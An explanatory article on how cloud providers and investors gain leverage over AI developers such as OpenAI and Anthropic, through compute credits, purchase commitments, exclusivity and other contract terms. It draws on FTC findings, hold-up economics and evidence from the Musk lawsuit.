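# How cloud providers and investors can pressure AI developers: compute credits, contracts and lawsuits

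## Why AI developers depend on cloud companies, and when dependence becomes power

OpenAI and Anthropic are AI developers, companies that train frontier models (the most advanced of their day). They rent most of their computing power from a few much larger companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These cloud providers have also invested billions of dollars in the two developers, resell their models to other businesses, and build competing models. The arrangement has paid for a good deal of the recent progress in AI. It also means that a developer may find it hard to refuse a request from one of its backers, the investors and cloud providers it relies on for money or computing power. How hard depends mostly on what each side would do if the relationship ended.

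### What compute is and why developers rent it

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electric power used to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets the billions of numbers inside a model. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as the model has customers. Both run on chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft each design their own chips. The chips also need buildings, networks to connect them, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

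Much of what outsiders know about how AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies comes from a US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet to answer questions and hand over documents about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In a document given to the staff, one cloud provider had written that the quality of results on many AI tasks was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources". If that is right, a developer without enough compute will fall behind even if its researchers are excellent.

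Cost is the obvious reason AI developers rent computing power. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, and Amazon's was $30.5 billion in half a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in the following two years. A young company could hardly have paid to build data centres as well.

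For Anthropic, at least, lack of cash no longer explains much of its dependence on cloud companies. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But it needs computing capacity faster than it can build it. Amodei told a developer conference in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. A data centre takes longer than a quarter to build, so Anthropic leased an existing one from SpaceX, which owns a rival AI laboratory.

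Amazon, Google and Microsoft also designed AI chips that they did not sell when the FTC staff wrote, so a developer that wanted to use Google's had to become a customer of Google's cloud. Software makes switching harder too. Nvidia's widely used programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and code for one kind of chip may not run on another. Richard Werner, a partner at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, explains in *Where Dependence Sits* (2026) that engineers fit a model's design, its training software and the underlying hardware to one another, so moving the work elsewhere takes serious engineering and may make the model run worse. Economists call the money, time and engineering that a move would take *switching costs*. These build up even when the contract leaves the developer free to go.

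### One backer, several roles

Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns shares in it, offers Anthropic's Claude models to Google's cloud customers and competes with it through its own Gemini models. Microsoft has held the same four roles towards OpenAI. Each role is ordinary on its own, but it is less ordinary for one company to hold all four towards a single customer.

These roles give a backer conflicting interests. As a shareholder, Google gains when Anthropic prospers. As a supplier, it gains when Anthropic pays more for chips, which leaves Anthropic with less money. A reseller wants early and preferably exclusive access to the newest model, while a rival has some reason to welcome a delay. The org chart doesn't show which interest will prevail on a given day, and together they don't give a backer a general wish either to pressure the developer or to leave it alone.

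According to public reports that FTC staff collected, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The staff found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies significant equity, some rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. The cloud companies could also see confidential information, including the developers' finances, infrastructure needs and custom usage data, which gives them a good idea of how much a developer can pay.

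The staff obscured many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which terms applied to which partnership. Their documents stop at September 2024, and they took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. Britain's competition authority opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and has closed both.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose stated purpose was to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it set up a profit-making subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, partly in credits for its own cloud. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation,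 kept control, and Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% after the change. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is another large shareholder. Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI give it influence well beyond its shareholding. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, as of April 2026 Microsoft had access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, could build OpenAI's models into its own products and resell them through its Azure cloud, and had a revenue-sharing arrangement with OpenAI. In return, OpenAI had promised to buy a very large amount of cloud services, though it had gradually negotiated more freedom to use other clouds.

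Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, whose stated purpose was to make advanced AI safe. Anthropic is therefore a *safety-motivated developer*, one that says it will accept some commercial cost for the sake of safety. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board, and the founders hold a special class of share. Amazon and Google are the main early backers, and both stand to profit greatly from a sale of shares in the company, which was last valued at $965 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. Microsoft also invested late in 2025. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner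 found no sign that Amazon had rights over Anthropic's technology like those Microsoft has over OpenAI's, and no widely reported revenue sharing. In the S-1, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a warning that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, singled out from the more usual ones. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had still played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

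### What counts as leverage

*Leverage* is the ability to change a developer's decision by making one of its options less attractive. A supplier doesn't get this power just because a customer depends on it. A bakery cannot open without electricity, but the electricity company has no say in what it bakes. The company would gain nothing from having a say, and in most places the law would stop it from cutting off a customer who pays.

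A cloud provider can pressure a developer without saying anything. Suppose a developer is considering holding back a new model for two more months of safety tests, but its cloud provider, which resells the model, would prefer to have it now. The provider's chief executive might make a spoken threat by calling to say that the developer will lose its place in the queue for new chips if it delays. Even without that call, the developer's managers might release the model on time because they know who allocates the chips and have a fair idea of what that person wants. This unspoken threat works only as long as the managers believe that the provider would act.

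The developer's managers might skip the new model's tests even if nobody at the provider knew about them. The developer owes a large sum for compute every month, regardless of its sales, and two months without the new model's revenue would hurt. The bill is a *standing incentive*, a cost built into the developer's situation that affects its choices whether or not any backer is paying attention.

Spoken threats, unspoken threats and standing incentives leave different evidence. A spoken threat may turn up in emails or sworn testimony, but an unspoken one seldom leaves a record, and outsiders can't tell whether a developer gave in to silent pressure or changed its mind. Standing incentives are the easiest to document, because contracts and securities filings disclose them. For instance, Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic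 has committed to billions of dollars of compute while its own customers are free to leave at any time. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. But documenting an incentive does not show that anybody acted on it.

### The hold-up problem

In economics, *hold-up* means demanding better terms from a business partner after the partner has made investments that would be worth less elsewhere. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) used the example of a printing press to explain it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

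A printer installs a press to serve one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs $4,000, so the printer breaks even. The best other customer nearby would pay $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000. Once the press is in place, the publisher says the newspaper business is bad and offers $4,000. The printer would lose money overall at that price but will probably accept, since every alternative is worse. The publisher could push the price down almost to $3,500. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 between that and the agreed price the appropriable quasi-rent, the part of the press's earnings that a partner can seize without losing the use of the press. Without a second customer nearby, $3,000 would be at risk, which is the $5,500 minus the $1,500 in running costs and the $1,000 the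 press could earn elsewhere.

The printer can also squeeze the publisher, which is closer to the relationship between a cloud provider and a developer. A newspaper has to be out by morning. If the publisher has no other press available, the printer can demand more than $5,500, perhaps by inventing breakdowns that nobody can disprove. The printer can even threaten to break the contract openly and take the press away. Klein and colleagues argue that this threat is credible, although it is illegal and a court might forbid it, because even a short stoppage does the publisher so much harm. They add that courts are slow. Nearly three years after Westinghouse cancelled contracts to supply uranium, its customers' lawsuits were still unresolved.

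A footnote in the same article explains that newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, because a book can wait and can be printed anywhere in the country. By that reasoning, a developer's exposure depends on which work it has placed with a provider. A training run can be delayed by some weeks, though the delay does some harm. Inference is more like printing a morning newspaper, because customers notice within minutes when it stops.

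Competition among cloud companies protects an AI developer mainly before it signs a contract, when it can play several suppliers of AI chips off against one another. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, explained why this protection fades. Once the winning bidder and the customer have invested in each other, no outsider can compete on equal terms, and a market of many becomes a relationship between two. Williamson called this the fundamental transformation. The investments can be in knowledge as well as machinery. Staff on both sides learn each other's systems and develop a shared shorthand, none of which carries over to a new supplier. Either side can then haggle over the gains from working together whenever circumstances change and the contract needs adjusting.

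Williamson assumed only that some people take unfair advantage some of the time, and that it is hard to tell in advance who they are. He also noticed that the people who run a contract from day to day often come to trust one another, and may refuse to take part when their own company tries to take unfair advantage of the other side.

This matters because a contract can't settle everything in advance. Grossman and Hart (1986) argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that the owner of an asset decides how it is used when a contract doesn't cover the situation. If a publisher has a contract for a certain number of copies and then wants a second printing, the owner of the press decides whether it happens. A compute contract may likewise promise a number of chips by a certain date without specifying who gets the next batch in a shortage, which leaves that decision to the owner of the data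 centre.

Their model has two stages. Two managers first sign a contract, which can settle little more than who owns what, and each then invests in the relationship. Later they learn what needs doing and renegotiate at no cost. These talks never fail in the model, but if they did, each owner would use their own assets however suited them best. That hypothetical outcome still determines how the managers divide the gains. Because both foresee this, each gives the outcome 50% of the weight when deciding what to invest, which distorts their investments. Similarly, a backer's ability to withhold something could shape a developer's plans for years, even if the backer never withholds anything.

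Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), reported that researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of the theory and related ideas by 2006, with broadly favourable results. This is a strong record for the theory's central prediction, which is about when a firm will make something itself and when it will buy it. Firms that behave as predicted are acting as if hold-up were a danger, but their behaviour is little evidence of how often hold-up happens. The best known historical example, between General Motors and Fisher Body, the maker of its car bodies, is disputed. Klein (1988) returned to it at length in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article on why firms exist started this line of research, later studied the history and concluded that Fisher Body had never held up General Motors.

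### Splitting the value of a deal

The theory becomes easier to use with numbers. An *outside option* is what a party would get if it walked away. The *surplus* is whatever the deal is worth beyond the two outside options put together. Grossman and Hart assume that the parties share this surplus equally, which matches a well-known solution to the bargaining problem by the mathematician John Nash:

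share of one side = its outside option + ½ × (value of the deal − both outside options)

Grossman and Hart assumed the equal split for convenience and expected their results to hold under many other ways of dividing the gains.

In an invented example, a developer and a cloud provider can make a deal worth $100 million. Without the deal, the developer could get $90 million elsewhere, while the provider would get nothing because its machines would stand idle. The deal therefore creates a surplus of $10 million. They split it equally, so the developer ends up with $95 million and the provider with $5 million.

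Next, suppose the developer has spent two years fitting its software to this provider's chips, and leaving would now yield only 40. The deal is still worth 100, but the surplus has grown to 60. The provider gets half of that, or 30, without having improved its service.

Finally, if the provider finds another customer who would pay 50 for the same machines, the surplus shrinks to 10 again. The provider gets 50 plus half of the surplus, or 55, and the developer gets 45.

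| Invented case | Developer's outside option | Provider's outside option | Surplus | Developer gets | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can easily leave | 90 | 0 | 10 | 95 | 5 |
| Lock-in | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| Lock-in, and provider can re-let for 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 55 |

For each point the developer's outside option falls, the developer gets half a point less from the deal, and for each point the provider's outside option rises, the provider gets half a point more. A chip shortage does both, because it leaves the developer without a good alternative and gives the provider a queue of other customers. This happened in 2023, when some developers reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips, according to FTC staff. A glut would strengthen the developer's position, because a provider with empty data centres badly needs the developer's business.

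The table assumes that the parties bargain from scratch in each case. Strictly speaking, hold-up occurs after they have signed a contract. Suppose they agreed on the first row, 95 to the developer and 5 to the provider, and the lock-in came afterwards. If the relationship then broke up, the developer would fall from 95 to 40, a loss of 55, while the provider would lose only its 5. Because the developer would lose so much more, it has reason to take the provider's threat to walk away seriously. Under the equal-split rule, a new round of bargaining would move 25 from the developer to the provider.

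### What the model leaves out

Grossman and Hart's model leaves out reputation. They say in a footnote that they treat the relationship as a single event and ignore the effects of repeated dealing. Klein and colleagues, however, thought the loss of future business was a major check on bad behaviour, since no contract can cover everything and lawsuits are expensive. Cloud companies sell to a large part of the economy, so one that cut off a well-known customer to win an argument would give all its other customers a reason to divide their business among several providers.

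Repeated dealing also matters between the two parties themselves, especially when one owns shares in the other. If the provider in the example owned a fifth of the developer, a break that cost the developer 55 would cost the provider 11 through its shares, on top of the 5 it would lose as a supplier. A large stake gives a backer more ways to influence the developer, but it also makes the backer's harshest threat, ending the relationship, more expensive to carry out.

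The model includes only one provider. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, and an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought that this gave it more room for error than a smaller laboratory has. If a developer with four suppliers has a dispute with one, it loses only part of its compute, but in a tight market the other three may have no spare capacity to replace it. The same analyst also distinguished capacity that is under contract from capacity that has its power and permits and is running.

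The last omission matters most for safety. The model is about price, but a backer may want something else, such as an earlier release or an end to some testing. Suppose that skipping a set of safety tests would be worth 10 to the provider and would cost the developer 20. If the two could bargain without friction, the developer would pay the provider between 10 and 20 to drop the demand, and the tests would go ahead. The provider's leverage would raise the developer's expenses without changing its conduct.

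Real negotiations may not go that way. A contract in which a developer pays to be left alone about safety would be odd, and would look worse if the press reported it. The people who run a safety-motivated developer may also refuse to put a price on the tests, and the equal-split rule can't be applied without one. And a developer that needs its cash for compute bills may give way on its conduct because it has nothing else to offer.

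## Investment paid in compute credits

An investor that pays for a developer's shares partly in computing time can leave the developer short of cash from the first day. *Compute credits* are a prepaid or donated allowance that the developer can spend only on one provider's cloud services. FTC staff call it *circular spending* when a developer spends a provider's investment on that provider's services. Credits are a very direct form of this, because the money never leaves the provider.

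### From the headline to the revenue

In an invented example, a cloud provider announces a $100 million investment in a developer in return for a tenth of its shares. It will pay $30 million in cash and $70 million in credits, in two equal *tranches*, or instalments, a year apart. The developer gets the first $15 million in cash and $35 million in credits on the day of the announcement. When it trains a model, the provider deducts the machine time from the credits at an agreed price. The provider can book the credits as cloud revenue as they are used, up to the full $70 million, because the developer has in effect paid for its compute with shares.

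The credits cost the provider much less than $70 million. If it spends 40 cents on machines, power and staff for each dollar of compute at list price, the credits cost it $28 million and the whole investment costs it $58 million. The credits are also worth less than $70 million to the developer, which cannot use them to pay salaries or another provider's bill. If the developer could have bought the same compute elsewhere for $50 million, it has no reason to value the credits at more than that.

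| Invented example, $ million | Headline | Cost to provider | Worth to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Credits | 70 | 28 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 80 |

Both sides can gain from this, since the provider gives up $58 million and the developer receives credits worth $80 million. But the developer has handed over shares as if it had received $100 million. Because those shares are a tenth of the company, the announcement implies a valuation of $1 billion, while the value the developer actually received implies $800 million.

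Credits cost the provider little only if it has spare capacity. If other customers would have paid $60 million for the same machine time, the credits cost the provider $60 million in lost sales, however little it spends on electricity.

Releasing the investment in tranches gives the provider more leverage. During the first year, the provider still holds half the investment, worth $40 million to the developer. If the two fall out, the developer may lose that half, and it can't use any credits left over from the first half at another provider. Under the contract, the provider has little leverage if the second tranche is due on a fixed date, and a lot if it can decide whether the developer has done well enough to receive it.

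### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2016 to 2019

Real figures for such deals seldom become public. Some did in 2026 because Elon Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but by then the court had released hundreds of pages of emails, slides and testimony. Musk's lawyers picked many of the exhibits to support his case, so they are a partial record. The emails about discounts are still good evidence of what Microsoft thought it was buying, because its executives wrote them years before the lawsuit.

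Amazon was OpenAI's first cloud provider. According to an August 2016 Microsoft slide deck found by GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million. That contract was about to expire, and Sam Altman complained that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, especially the marketing it wanted in return. He told Musk that he had negotiated a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. According to the slides, Microsoft wanted the deal because it could take a well-known customer from Amazon and hoped for a "halo effect" on its new GPU service and a new audience of developers and startups.

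OpenAI had agreed to pay Microsoft $10 million for services with a list price of $60 million, according to internal Microsoft emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. It paid $0.24 for an hour on a GPU instead of $1.15. The difference is evidently the $50 million that Altman called a donation, yet Microsoft projected a loss of only $15 million. If that projection covered the full cost of the service, Microsoft could supply $60 million of computing for about $25 million, or 42 cents per dollar of list price. OpenAI used up its three-year allowance in half that time.

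In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a professional player at the video game *Dota 2*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, congratulated OpenAI, and Altman soon replied asking for help with the next stage, a match between teams of five. The project would need "something like $300M at Azure list prices", and OpenAI could pay only part of that. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reports that Jason Zander, who ran Azure, thought the request made sense only if it brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently. He was willing to treat a modest loss as a marketing expense, but he called the deal a non-starter because his team estimated that it would cost about $150 million more than the existing contract.

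Altman then proposed a different deal, in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox division on gaming and share its technology and intellectual property in exchange for more support for the *Dota 2* research. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for the $35 million to $50 million of extra credits. Microsoft's refusal to extend the discount was enough for OpenAI to offer its technology, though nobody at Microsoft seems to have threatened anything.

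Microsoft had less success when it tried to influence the research itself. Its marketing staff believed Nadella opposed publicity about machines beating humans. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, suggested to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that they work together on extending human intellect instead. Horvitz reported that the conversation was friendly but that Brockman showed little interest.

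By January 2018 Nadella was complaining that Microsoft was only renting out hardware at a discount and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". But he also worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Azure publicly. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reported that Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave and then "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition".

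Microsoft turned down the *Dota 2* project anyway, and OpenAI took it to Google. OpenAI had good alternatives in these years. Three of the largest technology companies were interested in its business, it had already changed its main cloud provider once, and Microsoft's executives knew it could do so again. The discounts were partly a result of that competition.

In July 2019 Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI and secured the right to invest another $1 billion, according to filings reported by GeekWire. In return it became OpenAI's only cloud provider and received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Scott admitted to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of game-playing AI, but a closer look at how far ahead Google was in training models had left him "very, very worried". Microsoft's return on its stake was capped, though at a very high level. Eight days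 before the announcement, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, wrote in an email that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure revenue.

Nadella testified in May 2026 that the arrangement had been commercial from the beginning, not charity, and that Microsoft had offered the early discounts in the expectation of promotional benefits (Quartz, 2026). He also told jurors that Microsoft had lost $15 million on the discounted computing (The American Bazaar, 2026), the same figure as in the old projection. The emails largely support his account, although Altman used the word "donation". Microsoft's motive stayed commercial, but its demands grew. In 2016 it wanted publicity and a customer, and three years later it wanted exclusivity, a licence and a large share of OpenAI's future cloud spending.

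### The $10 billion of 2023

Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and announced a further $10 billion in January 2023. In 2022, OpenAI's staff had a revenue target of $100 million. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, said in a deposition that Altman had told her it was important to reach the target "to receive Microsoft's continued investments". In her notes from the time, she wrote that Altman reported Nadella and Scott saying the next investment depended on it. OpenAI expanded its sales team and built up its business for corporate customers.

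This account of what Nadella and Scott said is second-hand, and Altman may have found it convenient to blame a demanding investor for a target he wanted anyway. Even so, it is good evidence that the prospect of more money affected how OpenAI's managers set their goals. The investor could apply this pressure without putting the target in a contract, because OpenAI needed another funding round and only the investor could decide whether to provide it.

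Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported in November of that year that Microsoft had wired OpenAI only a fraction of the $10 billion it had announced. The funding came in tranches, and a significant portion was cloud computing instead of cash. Albergotti relied on unnamed people familiar with the agreement, gave no figures for the amount wired or the portion provided as computing, and got no comment from the companies. The story appeared the day after OpenAI's board fired Altman, when the undelivered money gave Microsoft a good deal of leverage.

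FTC staff wrote that Microsoft had publicly stated that it invested $13 billion in OpenAI by September 2024. In the quarterly report they cite, Microsoft wrote that it had "made total funding commitments of $13 billion", so OpenAI may not have received all of the promised money by then.

Microsoft has also received money from OpenAI. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, said in testimony the jury heard in 2026 that the company's total revenue from the OpenAI relationship was roughly $9.5 billion. That is about 73% of the $13 billion. But OpenAI also had paying customers and other investors by then, so it is unclear from the total how much of the $9.5 billion was originally Microsoft's own money.

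### What FTC staff found about credits and discounts

The FTC study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which the agency chose because press reports suggested they were the largest. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand information from companies even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. The five companies had to hand over their agreements, explain the strategic reasons for them, and provide material on how the partnerships affected product releases and oversight. The agency also asked about competition, including for scarce inputs such as compute, and about what the companies had told other governments.

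Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than the $2.55 billion Google had invested. Its reported commitment to Amazon was at least $4 billion, not counting anything it promised in return for Amazon's second $4 billion. The contracts are confidential, and these figures come from press reports. If they are right, Google's investment could not cover Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, and Anthropic had to find the rest from customers or other investors.

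One of the cloud companies had said publicly that the team that decided to invest was separate from the team that negotiated the cloud contract, though both could still work for the same chief executive. But internal documents suggested to FTC staff that several of the companies regarded the investment and the contract as linked. One provider's list of reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity for a large cloud commitment.

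The partnerships also gave developers cheaper compute. Some of the discounts were significantly larger than certain discounts the providers advertise. Google, for example, publicly offered about 56% off some GPU services for a three-year commitment. FTC staff did not look at what other big customers had negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the developers paid less because they were partners or because they bought so much. A provider has more leverage if the discount depends on the partnership, because a developer could get a discount based on volume from a competitor too.

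FTC staff warned that their study, which also examined control rights and switching costs, was not a formal legal or economic analysis. It relied on a narrow set of documents, and some of the terms applied to only one or two of the partnerships. Staff cautioned against assuming that other cloud companies and developers have similar arrangements. The study is best read as evidence that such terms exist at the top of the industry. It provides little information about how often a provider has used them to influence a developer.

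### The case for credits

A laboratory with no product and no profits can't easily borrow money for a supercomputer. At the trial, the judge asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, whether the technology could have become powerful without substantial capital. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he answered, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He compared the difference to that between an ant and a cat. According to OpenAI, Musk told it in December 2018 to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

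Credits suit this situation because the investor already owns what the developer needs. They also lower the investor's risk. One provider noted in a document for the FTC that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines to others or use them itself. An investor who had paid in cash would have had no comparable fallback. If a provider would back research with credits but not with cash, the developer may well be better off with restricted credits than with no investment.

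Nadella testified that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when other investors would not. This is plausible for the first billion dollars. Fortune reported that Gates had warned him he was going to "burn this billion dollars". The claim is less true of earlier years, when Amazon supplied cheap compute before Microsoft arrived, and Google took on the project that Microsoft had declined.

Nadella also said that Microsoft had taken "all the risk". Paying partly in compute limited that risk, but by how much depends on what else Microsoft could have done with the machines. Compute limits the risk less if the provider would otherwise have used it for its own models. According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and its own AI researchers had to go without. Bloomberg's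 *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion from the $13 billion investment, though Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

### From credits to purchase commitments

It is hard to say how much of the newest investment in AI developers still consists of credits, because the deal terms exposed by lawsuits and regulators mostly predate 2025. Credits can't have made up much of the total for Anthropic, at least. By Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, the company still had nearly all the money it had raised, which makes sense only if most investors paid in cash.

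AI developers have also promised to spend much more on compute than their cloud investors have put in. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure, about 19 times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested by early 2023. Even if OpenAI spent all of that investment on Azure, it would cover only about 5% of the commitment, and OpenAI would have to earn or raise the rest.

A cash investment that comes with a promise to spend it on the investor's cloud resembles a credit, except that the developer can use the cash for salaries or safety research until the cloud bill arrives. However, a developer that has promised to buy $250 billion of compute owes that money, whereas one that leaves credits unused only loses an allowance.

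## Contract terms that tie a developer to its backers

OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud when the two companies rewrote a contract that already governed where OpenAI could buy chips, who could sell its models and what Microsoft could learn about them. Such terms can bind a developer long after it has spent the investment that came with them.

Neither company has published the whole contract. Outsiders know its terms from announcements, heavily redacted reports by regulators, and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), but it filed its papers confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

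### Exclusivity, parity and first refusal

*Exclusivity* is a promise to buy from, or sell through, only one partner. OpenAI promised Microsoft both. It had to get its compute from Microsoft and run its models on Azure, including those that other companies used through its API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

A developer that promises to buy from only one provider cannot turn to another while the promise lasts. If Azure had no spare chips, OpenAI could not simply rent some from Amazon. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision that drew on both companies' internal documents, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wrote that control of OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". The CMA also found that an action or requirement of Microsoft's, blacked out in the decision, had made it harder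 for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

A weaker promise is *parity*, which means treating a partner at least as well as anyone else. FTC staff found that one developer could not release a new model in its own API before its partner's cloud had it, or offer its direct customers a substantially better one. According to another document, the terms a provider sought included simultaneous releases, the same features and prices, and equal commission for its salespeople. Parity doesn't force a developer to release anything, but a developer that wanted to try a new model on its own customers for a month, where it could watch for misuse, might have to offer it to the provider's customers as well.

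A *right of first refusal* lets a partner take a deal before the developer gives it to anyone else. Suppose OpenAI needs 10,000 more chips and Oracle offers them for $300 million a year. OpenAI must first give Microsoft the chance to supply them. If Microsoft says yes, Oracle has wasted weeks of work on its offer and may not bother to make one next time. The right can weaken competition for a developer's business even when the partner seldom uses it. The CMA redacted the conditions on which Microsoft could supply the compute, so the real arrangement may have been milder or stricter than this example.

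### Licences, embedded staff and confidential data

Microsoft's licence to use and resell OpenAI's models would protect it if the partnership ended. In November 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would "have all of the rights to continue the innovation", and that it also had the people, compute and data. The licence improved Microsoft's outside option in bargaining but not OpenAI's.

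A licence is worth more to a company whose staff know how to use the technology. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a Californian news site, Nadella testified that Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and would later be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. One company in the FTC study called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another document described a partnership as a bridge until the provider's own model became competitive, and at least one provider planned to train its own models on its partner's output. A developer in such a partnership is helping its backer become a competitor that will need it less over time.

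Some backers see detailed data about a developer's business. One provider received weekly revenue trends and customer updates. Another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI's infrastructure needs. Such information helps a cloud company decide where to build data centres, which also benefits the developer. But the provider can also see when the developer will next run short of chips, and so when to ask for better terms.

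A backer's licence to a developer's technology can affect which companies the developer buys. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf, a startup whose AI coding tool competed with Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft's contract gave it access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, and that OpenAI did not want it to have Windsurf's. The purchase fell through in July, and Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed the startup's technology instead. It isn't clear how much the dispute with Microsoft contributed. If it was the main reason, Microsoft's licence prevented the acquisition without Microsoft having to forbid it.

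### Revenue share

A *revenue share* gives a backer a fixed percentage of a developer's sales. For example, if a model brings in $100 million a month and costs $70 million to run, the developer would normally keep $30 million. If the developer owes its backer 20% of sales, the backer gets $20 million and the developer keeps $10 million.

Delaying that model for a month of safety tests would cost the backer twice as much as it would cost the developer. If the backer also rents out the machines, it would lose that income too unless it found another customer. The revenue share reduces the developer's loss from a delay, but it gives the backer a stronger reason to object.

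### What it costs to move

FTC staff divided switching costs into contractual and technical ones. Contractual costs include spending commitments. Anthropic's reported $4 billion commitment to Amazon ran for five years from September 2023, and Anthropic would owe the money even if another provider offered cheaper chips. Some clouds also charge *egress fees* for moving data out, which add up for a company with very large training datasets. The staff suspected that developers may accept a longer commitment than they otherwise would because it comes packaged with the investment.

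The technical work of switching cloud providers depends on whether the developer also changes the type of chip it uses. Engineers can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, to another company's machines. If those machines have the same kind of chip, the remaining work is mostly in storage, networking, security and the provider's management software. If the chip is different, as in a move from Nvidia's to Amazon's Trainium, engineers also have to rewrite the software that interacts directly with it, then check that the model still gives the same answers at an acceptable speed.

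OpenAI made such a move between clouds after agreeing in July 2019 to transfer its services to Azure. FTC staff found a change to OpenAI's public code labelled "move to azure" and dated December 2020, 17 months after the agreement. This is thin evidence, since one late change doesn't show how many engineers worked on the transfer or whether it delayed their research. The staff did not estimate how much money or how many working hours any move took.

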